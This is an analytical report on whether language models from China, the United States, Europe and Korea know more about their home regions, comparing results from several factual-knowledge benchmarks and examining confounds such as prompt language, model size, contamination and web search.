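| Model | Developer origin | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | China | 74.0 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | China | 28.0 | 72.4 |
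| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | United States | 69.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | United States | 54.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | United States | 51.3 | 75.1 |

Here a Chinese model, ERNIE, comes first on both tests. The Chinese group has a home-region advantage of 7.8 points, but this averages two very different results. Measured against the American average, DeepSeek V3.2 has an advantage of 24.0 points and ERNIE a disadvantage of 8.3. DeepSeek is by far the weakest model on the English test and ERNIE the strongest, as one would expect if the calculation mostly reflects general ability. ERNIE leads Gemini 3 Pro, its closest rival, by 4.7 points in English and 2.0 in Chinese, so it has no home-region advantage over that model. This is a little surprising, because many of the questions in Chinese SimpleQA come from an encyclopaedia run by Baidu, which makes ERNIE.

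By September 2026, when DeepSeek described its next model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot had all released successors to the models in the V4 table. The new report includes SimpleQA Verified, on which V4.1 Flash scored 42.3 before post-training, but no longer includes Chinese SimpleQA. Anyone who wants a current figure will probably have to run both sets of questions, and should keep the culture and science scores separate.

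### Ten models on traditional Chinese culture

A more recent comparison covers only Chinese culture. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 629 questions in Chinese about literary classics, poetry, opera, history, famous figures and general traditional knowledge. The six Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2, ByteDance's Doubao, a preview of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Ant Group's assistant Lingguang. The four American models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Web search and extended reasoning were off.

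Chinese models did better in all three formats:

| Format | Questions | Chinese lead, in points | Extra correct answers per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 456 | 6.5 | about 30 |
| Fill in the blank | 144 | 10.7 | about 15 |
| Short answer | 29 | 16.4 | about 5 |

The Chinese models' largest lead, 16.4 points on the short-answer questions, is also the least certain. There are only 29 of these questions, so each one changes a model's score by 3.4 points, and a single model can change the average substantially. GPT-5.1 got 6 right, while Kimi K2, the best model, got 24. If GPT-5.1 had got 17 right, the Chinese lead would have been 6.9 points.

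The marking of short answers also seems strict in ways that have little to do with knowledge. Two researchers in Chinese language and literature marked each answer, and a third decided when they disagreed. They found some real errors. For example, when GPT-5.1 was asked for three poems about the winter solstice, it included one about the Cold Food Festival, which falls in spring. But Claude lost the mark for a question on the origin of the imperial calendar because both markers found its answer too brief. Claude had replied that the astronomical bureau compiled the calendar and that the emperor reviewed it before it was issued across the country. The study's rule was to accept any answer consistent with the core of the reference answer.

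How the researchers entered the questions may have encouraged short replies. They split the question sets into parts for models such as Lingguang that couldn't handle a whole set at once, so other models apparently received far more questions in one message. A model answering 29 questions together will probably write less about each. In the instruction quoted in the paper, the researchers asked only for correct answers and didn't mention length.

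The closed questions have a different weakness, which is that models may well have seen them and their answers in training. Liu and colleagues took the questions from the code-sharing site GitHub, and as their reference for the data they cite a 2018 notice about a student quiz on traditional culture at a college in Xiamen. Kimi K2 answered all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions correctly, which would be surprising even for an excellent model, since most answer keys contain a few mistakes. If Chinese companies were more likely to collect this material, part of their models' lead comes from having memorized this one quiz.

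The paper's figures for each format are more reliable than its commentary. The commentary describes the gaps of 6.52 and 10.71 points as bigger than the gap of 16.38, and later says fill-in questions have one of the largest gaps. It also says the Chinese models consistently averaged above 90%, although both groups averaged below 80% on short answers.

The study has no comparison questions about other regions or subjects, so nobody can calculate a home-region advantage from it alone. However, it cites a November 2025 general ranking by SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark, that placed GPT-5.1 first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, ahead of every Chinese model. If American models were at least as good in Chinese generally, their lower scores on culture suggest a home-region advantage for the Chinese models.

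The multiple-choice results support this, because they involve many questions and no judgement in marking. The 6.5-point lead understates the difference because scores can't exceed 100%. No model scored below 89.7%, so the American average must be between 89.7% and 93.5%, with the Chinese average at least 6.5 points higher. The American models therefore made, on average, at least 2.7 times as many mistakes as the Chinese models. A Chinese advantage on traditional culture probably persisted into late 2025, but this study can't establish how large it was.

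### Traditional Chinese medicine

The largest gap between Chinese and Western models comes from an older study of a narrower subject, traditional Chinese medicine. The field has its own theory of the body and methods of diagnosis, and its large literature on herbs and acupuncture is mostly in Chinese. In *Language and cultural bias in AI*, Zhu, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 140 multiple-choice questions from China's 2022 licensing exam for practitioners. They asked each question three times in Chinese and counted it as correct if at least two answers were right.

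The four Chinese models averaged 78.4% on the exam and the four Western ones 35.9%. All the Chinese models passed, with scores above 60%, and all the Western models failed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Western companies trained their models mainly on English text, which contains little about the subject. That is plausible, but the study did not include control questions in Chinese on ordinary medicine, which would have shown how much of the 42.5-point gap was specific to traditional medicine. The study tested models such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on 2 January 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

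A much larger test suggests that the gap persisted among small models. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) gave 38,279 licensing questions to 29 open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 39.6%, while Alibaba's Qwen2 with 1.5 billion scored 60.8%. None of the American OLMo models scored above 27%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing on single-answer questions.

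This study has no control questions either, but model size can serve as a rough substitute. Gemma is eight times as large as Qwen and almost certainly stronger on general tests, so general ability can't explain Qwen's 21-point lead. Huang and colleagues think the most plausible cause is the larger amount of Chinese text in Qwen's training data. They tested no other Chinese model family, so the result may not hold for models from other Chinese developers. Qwen may also have seen some of the questions in training, because they came from exam papers on the web.

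Chinese models have scored higher on conventional medicine too. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* reports scores of 93% or more for the DeepSeek models and about 75% for OpenAI's on China's national medical licensing exam. This gap of nearly 20 points suggests that part of the 2024 gap came from an advantage on Chinese exam material in general, although the two studies used different models.

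*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a control by testing models on both American and Chinese medical questions. On the American exam, DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 97% and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B about 95%. On the Chinese exams, DeepSeek scored 81.5% and Llama 52.0%. The Chinese model's lead was therefore more than 25 points larger on its home region's exams.

That figure is almost certainly misleading. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a retrained Llama, so most of its knowledge comes from an American company's pretraining. It also reasons through a question before answering, which the larger Llama model doesn't do. Bi and colleagues found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones by 20 to 40 points across their benchmark, enough to account for the whole difference. This difference in ability didn't show on the American exam because both models scored close to the maximum.

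## American and European models on their own regions

Studies suggest that American and European models have a smaller home-region advantage than Chinese models have on Chinese culture. The most useful of these studies comes from Inria, France's national computer science research institute. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models from Europe, North America and Asia on 8,640 quiz questions in French.

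### A French quiz for 30 models

The test, TriviaRoomQA, uses questions that volunteers wrote for human players on the free website OpenQuizzDB. It has 30 questions on each of 288 topics, including Ancient Egypt, Belgian beers and the celebrity news of February 2017. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The testing software calculates the probability a model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as its answer, so the model doesn't write a reply.

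Mosolova and Seddah used a Llama model to label each question with the continent it mainly concerns. Two people checked 100 of the labels and found 92% of them correct. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Developers | Models | Questions about Europe (4,288) | North America (1,955) | Asia (690) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 16 | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| North American | 10 | 53 | 61 | 59 |
| Asian | 4 | 44 | 51 | 49 |

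Although European models trailed North American ones by 1 point on questions about Europe and by 5 on questions about North America, the calculation used above for Chinese models gives them a home-region advantage of 4 points. The best model on questions about Europe was Aya Expanse 32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, with 70%. The best European models, Apertus 70B from Switzerland and ALIA 40B from Spain, scored 67%.

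The groups are more mixed than their names suggest. Only two of the four Asian models are Chinese, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the others come from Saudi Arabia and Japan. The European group includes Russia's YandexGPT and Sabiá, a Brazilian model that the paper lists under Portugal. The North American group includes two Canadian models. Without Sabiá, YandexGPT and the Canadian models, the European models lead the US ones by 3.6 points on Europe and trail them by 0.8 on North America. Whether European models lead on Europe depends on which models are included, but their home-region advantage is a little over 4 points either way.

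Mosolova and Seddah find a clearer pattern among the 19 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They say each group broadly outscores the others on questions about its own continent, and their detailed scores support this for the European and American models but not for the Asian ones. On Europe, the small European models average 50%, the American ones 48% and the Asian ones 42%. On North America, the American models average 56%, the European ones 54% and the Asian ones 50%. On Asia, the Asian models come last with 47%, and the other two groups average 54% each.

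Five of the 11 larger models are North American and five are European, although the paper attributes the weaker pattern among larger models to most of them being North American. The larger European models trail the North American ones by 1 point on Europe and 5 on North America, again a relative advantage of 4 points on their own region. Model size affects which group is ahead, but apparently not the European models' relative advantage on Europe.

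The Asian results are hard to interpret because the scoring method seems to suit Qwen poorly. Mosolova and Seddah reran the test in chat format, which adds the markup used in conversations. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 38% overall, below the 41% of Minerva, an Italian model about a quarter its size. That score almost certainly understates Qwen's knowledge, so the test is weak evidence of how well Chinese models answer questions about Asia.

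### What the European advantage consists of

The European average combines models with very different results. The next table compares seven of them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an American model of similar size. All figures are in points, and the last column shows the same calculation using chat-format scores.

| Model | Developer origin | Lead over Llama on Europe | Lead over Llama on North America | Home-region advantage | Same, in chat format |
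|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie 7B | France | 2 | −9 | 11 | 11 |
| Gaperon 8B | France | 3 | −7 | 10 | 12 |
| EuroLLM 9B | European Union | 1 | −7 | 8 | 8 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | −9 | −14 | 5 | 7 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 13 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Lucie, Gaperon and EuroLLM have the largest home-region advantages, mostly because they do worse than Llama on questions about North America. They are barely better than Llama on Europe. Lucie, for example, scores 2 points higher than Llama on European questions and 9 points lower on American ones.

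Salamandra, Ministral and Apertus beat Llama by a wide margin on both continents, so they have little or no home-region advantage. The margin of error on these differences is about plus or minus 4 points. Their lead depends on the format. Ministral is 13 points ahead of Llama on Europe in the main test but 1 point behind in chat format. The home-region advantage changes less between formats, by at most 4 points for any model in the table.

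A developer's country is a poor predictor of these results. Lucie, Gaperon and Ministral all come from France, but only Lucie and Gaperon have a large advantage on questions about their own region. Gaperon's developers trained it only on English and French, and Lucie's used five European languages. Mistral has not published comparable details for Ministral.

Mosolova and Seddah warn against drawing strong conclusions from scores by continent, because the topics differ. The African questions include well-known subjects such as Ancient Egypt, while the European ones include French cheeses and forgotten comedians. The home-region calculation removes most of this difference in difficulty, but it doesn't make the questions representative of Europe. The quiz has topics on Brittany, the stadiums of the French football league and the singer Johnny Hallyday, so the European questions are often about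 France or Belgium. A Spanish or Italian model could know its own country very well without scoring much higher on them.

Some of these questions were too hard for every model. For example, none of the 30 could pick the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer. Mosolova and Seddah also asked five French speakers about the six topics on which models did worst, which included French cheeses and the comedian Jean-Marie Bigard. The speakers did better than the models on average, though they had done worse on the models' six best topics.

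### Why facts about the United States are easy

Of the 30 models, 27 scored higher on North America than on Europe. The exceptions were Lucie and the two Gaperon models. Even LLaMmlein, which German researchers trained from scratch on German text alone, scored 44% on North America and 38% on Europe, so English training text can't be the whole explanation. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopaedias, news and entertainment in other languages also cover American subjects widely.

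The way people write quizzes probably adds to the effect. A French quiz writer will mostly ask about Americans famous enough to be known in France, such as Britney Spears or Clint Eastwood, but can also ask about a French comedian unknown abroad.

Official tests of civic knowledge show a similar pattern. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on six countries, using questions from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Every model, including those from Thailand, Sweden and South Korea, scored at least 83% on the United States. Scores ranged from 46% to 95% on Norway and from 23% to 88% on South Korea. American citizenship questions are easy to find online with their answers, so memorization may explain part of the difference.

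A fairer comparison uses the same kinds of fact for every country. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine countries with a multiple-choice test called XNationQA. The test covers 1,760 facts of four kinds: the years wars began, leaders' birth years, and the locations of national parks and UNESCO heritage sites. Each fact appears in four wordings in each of seven languages, which makes 49,280 questions.

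The table shows results for two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, and one French model, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Each figure is the simple average, in percent, of the results for the four kinds of fact across all seven languages.

| Country | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 71 | 65 |
| China | 82 | 65 | 62 |
| United Kingdom | 80 | 70 | 67 |
| India | 78 | 68 | 62 |
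| Japan | 77 | 63 | 62 |
| Spain | 73 | 57 | 59 |
| Germany | 71 | 58 | 59 |
| Mexico | 68 | 51 | 52 |
| Russia | 62 | 56 | 55 |

Both American models did best on questions about the United States, which ranked second for Mixtral. Europe as a whole had no such advantage, since all three models did better on China, India and Japan than on Spain or Germany. As Tanwar and colleagues point out, models can answer factual questions about a country well while performing poorly in its language.

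Mixtral trails Llama by 5 points on questions about the United States but roughly matches it across the three western European countries. This resembles the result from the French quiz, but it is weak evidence of a European advantage because Mixtral also matches Llama on Mexico and Russia, and trails it by 6 points on India, where neither developer is based.

Differences between countries may also reflect how obscure the facts are. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia. GPT-4 correctly dated 94% of the wars on China's list but only 31% of those on Russia's. This gap seems more likely to come from the greater obscurity of the wars on Russia's list than from a threefold difference in GPT-4's knowledge of the two countries' military history.

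The models are also old. GPT-4 and one of the others date from 2023, and the third dates from 2024. Tanwar and colleagues added Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 in an appendix but broke down their scores only by language, so the test can't show whether Qwen answers questions about China better than American models do.

### American counties

The good coverage of the United States doesn't extend to local government and everyday local life. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, tested models on 526 counties in 49 states. Their 14,782 questions came from three kinds of source:

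- 6,120 from official statistics, such as a county's median household income or how its unemployment rate compares with another county's
- 4,662 from local news articles published between April 2020 and December 2021
- 4,000 from local discussion groups on Reddit between January 2024 and March 2025

OpenAI's o3 wrote the questions from news and Reddit, and a smaller OpenAI model filtered out those that were vague, subjective or not really about the place. GPT-4o mini marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 96% of a sample of 200.

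Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest on questions with non-numerical answers, at 56.8%. Without search, Gemini scored 52.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 47.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 39.7%. GPT-4o, which got every American question right in the test by Chae and colleagues, scored 32.8%. The difference between GPT-4o's two results could be explained by its training data containing far more about the American constitution than about any one county.

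Some of the questions would be hard for any model answering from memory. The version of GPT-4o in the study came out in August 2024, before some of the Reddit discussions. Answers to numerical questions had to be within 2% of the official figure, and no model scored above 15.5% on them. The scores on non-numerical questions are a better measure of local knowledge, since few residents could state their county's median income that precisely.

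These county facts are mostly region-embedded, but foreign and American developers can collect the same English web pages. Even so, Alibaba's five Qwen3 models scored between 23% and 28%, while the American models without search scored between 33% and 53%. LocalBench has no questions about other countries, so this gap may only reflect a difference in general ability.

### National models against larger foreign ones

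Several governments and companies have backed "sovereign" models, which are meant to serve a country's language and culture better than American ones do. Chae and colleagues compared five such models with GPT-4o on the countries or regions they were built for:

| Questions about | Model | Developer | Score (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | Alibaba, China | 85 | 82 |
| France | Mistral 123B | Mistral, France | 95 | 98 |
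| South Korea | HyperCLOVA X | Naver, South Korea | 72 | 88 |
| Norway | Nordic Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden, Sweden | 61 | 95 |
| Thailand | Typhoon Llama 3 8B | SCBX, Thailand | 46 | 73 |

Only Qwen beat GPT-4o, by about four questions. Mistral trailed GPT-4o by about three. The model in the Norwegian comparison is Swedish, so the comparison doesn't strictly test a model on its own country, though AI Sweden built it for the Nordic languages in general.

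Familiarity with the exam may also partly explain Qwen's result. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a benchmark on which Alibaba reports its own models' scores. Qwen2-7B, with a tenth of the parameters, got exactly the same score as Qwen2-72B on these questions, though it did worse on the questions for all five other countries.

The Nordic and Thai models are versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that their developers trained further on local text. On questions about its home region, each scored about a point lower than the original Llama. The extra training added no measurable knowledge of the region, though it may have improved their command of the language.

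HyperCLOVA X is better evidence for national models, even though it scored 16 points below GPT-4o. It beat Mistral 123B by 14 points on South Korea but trailed it by 5 to 20 points on each of the other five countries, a large home-region advantage for a model that is weaker overall. A Korean user who could choose any model would still have been better off with GPT-4o, at least for questions like these.

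When the choice is limited to open-weight models, a Korean one can come out ahead. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, wrote 938 short questions on Korean culture, from traditional holidays to television shows. These were the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Developer origin | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B (Naver) | South Korea | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | United States | 28.3 |
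| Kanana 1.5 8B (Kakao) | South Korea | 27.7 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | South Korea | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | United States | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | China | 10.5 |
| VARCO 8B (NCSOFT) | South Korea | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | United States | 5.3 |

Naver's model beat a Google model twice its size and got twice as many answers right as a Llama model five times its size. Kakao's much smaller Kanana nearly matched the Google model. Ko and colleagues report that the ranking differs substantially from the one on the English SimpleQA, so general ability doesn't explain the Korean models' results.

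Several of the researchers work for Naver, which calls for some caution, but the method of choosing questions doesn't obviously favour the company. Ko and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four strong commercial models, including Naver's own, got it wrong. Their main comparison covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't show whether Naver's model would beat the best commercial models from abroad.

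Not every Korean developer did well, either. LG's EXAONE, with 32 billion parameters, scored no higher than Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and VARCO did no better than the Llama model of the same size.

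## Separating country of origin from language, size and search

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once. Naver's HyperCLOVA X beat a much larger Llama model on Korean culture, for example, but it was also the newer model, and the questions were in Korean. To find out how much a developer's country matters, a tester has to hold language, size, release date and search constant.

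### The full comparison

Suppose the tester has a Chinese and an American model of about the same size, released within a few months of each other. Both answer a set of questions about China, a similar set about the United States, and a control set not tied to any region. Each question is written in Chinese and English, and each model answers both versions once from memory and once with search. Three sets, two languages and two search settings give 12 scores per model. Adding a European model, questions about Europe and French prompts raises that to 24.

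If the Chinese model's lead is larger on China than on the United States in both languages, it has a home-region advantage that doesn't depend on the prompt's language. If the lead is larger on China only when the questions are in Chinese, the model has probably learned facts about China that it can't easily use in English. If the advantage disappears with search, it matters little to people whose chatbot looks things up. Even this design can't show why a model answers more accurately about its own region.

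The closest existing study, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), has no questions about China. It tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. In English, the American models averaged 28.3% on the Nigerian questions, the French model scored 17.0% and the two Chinese models averaged 16.5%. The order was the same on the British and American questions, so the ranking reflects general ability.

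The three American models scored 1 point higher, 8 points lower and 7 points higher on the United States than on Britain, an average difference of zero. All eight models together scored 1 point higher on the United States, so the American models showed no home-region advantage over the rest. With only 100 questions per country, though, the test could easily miss an advantage of a few points. Afolabi and colleagues note that they can't run the same check on the French and Chinese models because the test has no questions about France or China.

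Other tests have different gaps:

| Test | Questions about | Prompt language | Chinese models | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaFacts | Nigeria, UK, US | English and four others | Kimi, Qwen | None |
| INCLUDE-2.0 | 86 countries | Local language and English | Qwen only | None |
| TriviaRoomQA | All continents, mostly Europe | French, for scores by region | Qwen only | Two models, no scores by region |
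| Chinese SimpleQA | China and general subjects | Chinese | Many | Seven models, no scores by topic |
| LocalBench | US counties | English | Qwen only | Two American models |

None of them has published results for Chinese and American models of similar size on questions about both countries in both languages. XNationQA covers both countries in seven languages and could have come close, but it has no scores by country for Qwen.

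*KoLasSimpleQA*, a test in nine languages, also has part of the design. It separates general questions from language-specific ones, and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that models perform differently on the two. According to Ko and colleagues, the test has few questions per language and its data are not public.

### The same question in two languages

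INCLUDE-2.0, released in November 2026, has the most evidence on prompt language, because Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate each of its exam questions into English. A model can get a question right in both languages, only in the original, only in English, or in neither. The table gives the percentage of each outcome across all regional questions. The first and last columns are calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

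| Model | Developer origin | Both | Original only | English only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | China | 43.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 34.5 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 23.7 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

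A wrong answer in both languages suggests that the model hasn't stored the fact, while a right answer in only one suggests that it has but can't always retrieve it. Some right answers are also lucky. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random in both languages would be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time. But lucky guesses would add equally to the two middle columns, so a clear difference between those columns is meaningful.

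The four commercial models in the study, all American, do better in the original language than in English, by between 4.3 points (GPT-5.4-mini) and 9.7 points (Gemini). Of the 20 open-weight models, 18 do better in English, by up to 11.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Testing only in English would therefore make the commercial models look worse on regional facts and most open-weight models look better.

Open-weight models might do worse in the original language simply because they read it poorly. To allow for this, Romanou and colleagues take the questions a model gets right in English and calculate the share it gets wrong in the original language. They do this separately for regional and region-agnostic questions, then subtract:

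Extra regional loss = share lost on regional questions − share lost on region-agnostic questions

Any loss on region-agnostic questions comes from the language or from chance. Qwen 3 32B loses 32.7% of regional questions and 26.9% of region-agnostic ones. The extra loss of 5.8 points is the largest of any model, but more than four-fifths of the regional loss would have occurred on any subject. GPT-5.5 loses slightly less on regional questions than on region-agnostic ones.

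The extra loss doesn't follow the developer's country very closely. It is 3.9 to 5.8 points for the four Qwen models and −1.2 to 1.4 points for the European ones, but it is also 2.8 to 4.5 points for Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Local knowledge and law

For the commercial models, the benefit of the local language depends heavily on the type of question. These are their average scores, in percent:

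| Question type | Original language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 77.2 | 75.2 | 2.0 |
| Region-conditional | 73.7 | 68.4 | 5.3 |
| Region-anchored | 83.8 | 81.7 | 2.1 |
| Region-embedded | 69.3 | 60.8 | 8.5 |

In the original language, these models score 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions, which cover facts found mainly in local sources, than on region-anchored questions, which cover widely documented facts. The drop is larger in English, at 20.9 points, probably because models recall a local custom more easily in the language of the text they learned it from. Translation may also contribute, because the English name of a dish or ritual can omit the detail that identifies it, and people did not check all of GPT-5.5's translations.

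The models' instructions name the country, so it is clear which country's rules apply even when a region-conditional question, such as one about law, is asked in English. Claude Opus 4.7 still scores lower on these questions in English (67.7%) than in the original language (75.9%), while Qwen 3 32B scores higher in English (58.2% versus 54.6%).

These averages cover the whole world, so they are very weak evidence of how well any model answers questions about its home region. INCLUDE-2.0 has 12,005 questions from mainland China, 1,912 from Germany and 939 from France, but Romanou and colleagues publish no scores for individual models on any of the three. They report that models on average score 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on regional questions from mainland China, and 1.2 points lower in Chinese on those from Hong Kong.

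They also warn against comparing countries directly, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty. The home-region calculation would avoid much of this problem. Romanou and colleagues plan to release every model's answer to every question, so a tester could make that calculation for Qwen and Gemma on Chinese questions in both languages.

Prompt language can also change which facts a model mentions. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. Five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one answered questions about them in twelve languages. Models named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio in 85% of answers in Russian and in about half of those in other languages. Prompting in Chinese raised the share of answers that named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four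 centuries before Gutenberg, by 19 percentage points.

Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds that a model named that person by about 80%. For a claimant otherwise named in half of answers, that is a rise to about 64%. The estimate holds after Guey and colleagues adjust for differences between models, so the language effect isn't only due to which developers they tested. It measures how often models name a claimant, not how accurate they are, because these disputes have no agreed answer.

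### One language, several places

Questions asked in Chinese can test knowledge of places other than mainland China. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions used in five Chinese-speaking places. In Malaysia and Singapore, for instance, "kick ball" can mean a cup of Milo, the chocolate malt drink. In mainland slang, "planting grass" means making someone want a product. A question can have several right options, and a model has to select all of them and no others.

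| Model | Developer origin | Mainland China | Taiwan | Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 73.6 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | United States | 81.0 | 77.6 | 61.5 | 71.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | China | 69.2 | 75.6 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 36.5 |
| Baichuan-M2 | China | 74.6 | 31.2 | 47.9 | 63.2 | 10.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | France | 54.6 | 67.3 | 35.6 | 54.3 | 32.4 |
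| *Average of 11 models* | | 58.1 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 54.2 | 31.5 |
| *People* | | 85.6 | 83.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 | 79.5 |

People scored about as well on Singapore as on the other places, so harder questions alone don't explain the models' low scores there. DeepSeek leads on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Malaysia, while GPT-5.1 leads on Singapore and mainland China. GPT-5.1's 2-point lead on the mainland is within the margin of error, but DeepSeek clearly has no large advantage there. DeepSeek's 19-point lead on Hong Kong may be due more to language than to place, because most of those questions are in written Cantonese.

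Baichuan-M2 scores high on the mainland and much lower on Taiwan and Singapore, as one might expect of a Chinese model. But DeepSeek and Qwen both score higher on Taiwan than on the mainland. Zheng and colleagues test whether models understand local expressions, so their results don't show how well these models know each place's history or institutions. The results do show that a tester should record which place a Chinese question concerns, as well as its language.

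### Models of the same size

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but they don't improve evenly across subjects. In the INCLUDE-2.0 results, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scores 18.0 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on region-anchored questions, but only 10.8 points higher on region-embedded ones. Romanou and colleagues also find no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between English and other languages.

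The 2024 results from He and colleagues show how model size can distort a home-region advantage. The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scores 11.5 points higher than the 32-billion version on Natural Science, but only 2.6 points higher on Chinese Culture. If the home-region advantage is a model's lead over a foreign model on Chinese Culture minus its lead on Natural Science, the larger version's advantage over the same foreign model would be 8.9 points smaller, although both versions come from the same company.

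The next table uses those results to compare four Chinese open-weight models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is roughly the same size. All five came out in 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all the questions are in Chinese. The figures are in points.

| Model | Developer | Lead on Chinese Culture | Lead on Natural Science | Home-region advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | Zhipu | 20.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
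| InternLM2.5-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 17.0 | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | 8.7 | −0.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 11.6 | 11.3 | 0.3 |

The margin of error on each advantage is about 8 points either way. Three of the four models have an advantage that neither size nor the Chinese language can explain. Qwen has no such advantage, because it beats Llama by about the same amount on both topics. The larger Qwen2.5-72B has no such advantage over Llama 3.1 70B either (−2.6 points).

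Alibaba's Qwen is the only Chinese model family in INCLUDE-2.0, TriviaRoomQA and LocalBench. If Qwen models have a smaller home-region advantage than those of other Chinese developers, these tests would underestimate that advantage for Chinese models as a whole.

A European comparison at similar size shows a smaller home-region advantage. In Mosolova and Seddah's French quiz, the European model EuroLLM 22B trails Gemma 3 27B by 10 points on questions about Europe and by 14 on questions about North America. Its relative advantage on Europe is therefore 4 points, which is about the average for European models and roughly as large as the margin of error.

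Release dates also matter. Gemma 4 31B scores 7.4 points higher overall on INCLUDE-2.0 than Gemma 3 27B, a larger gap than the 4.3 points between Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Some of the 7.4 points may come from reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues switched on for Gemma 4 but not for Gemma 3. Matching two models by size alone could therefore leave a difference as large as many of the regional ones.

### What search changes

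On Chinese SimpleQA, adding Google search results cut GPT-4o's lead over the very small Qwen2.5-3B from 42.4 points to 9.3. Most of that gap came from model size, so it is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, which is much stronger than Qwen2.5-3B, was 2.3 points without search and 0.6 with it.

Search probably works better on this test than it would on ordinary questions, because He and colleagues dropped questions whose answers conflicted with search results. They don't break down the scores with search by topic, so it is unclear whether search removes the Chinese models' lead on Chinese culture.

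In other tests, search widened the gap between models. Mosolova and Seddah gave two small models a search tool for their French quiz. Qwen3.5 9B rose from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 63%, so Qwen went from 4 points behind to 16 points ahead. Mosolova and Seddah suggest that Qwen may be better at writing search queries, which is a separate skill from knowing about France.

Search can even lower a model's score. On Gao and colleagues' non-numerical questions about American counties, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 points but cut GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. (The paper gives Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but that matches the difference from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.) On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's score from 6.2% to 15.5% and left Gemini's at 12.8%.

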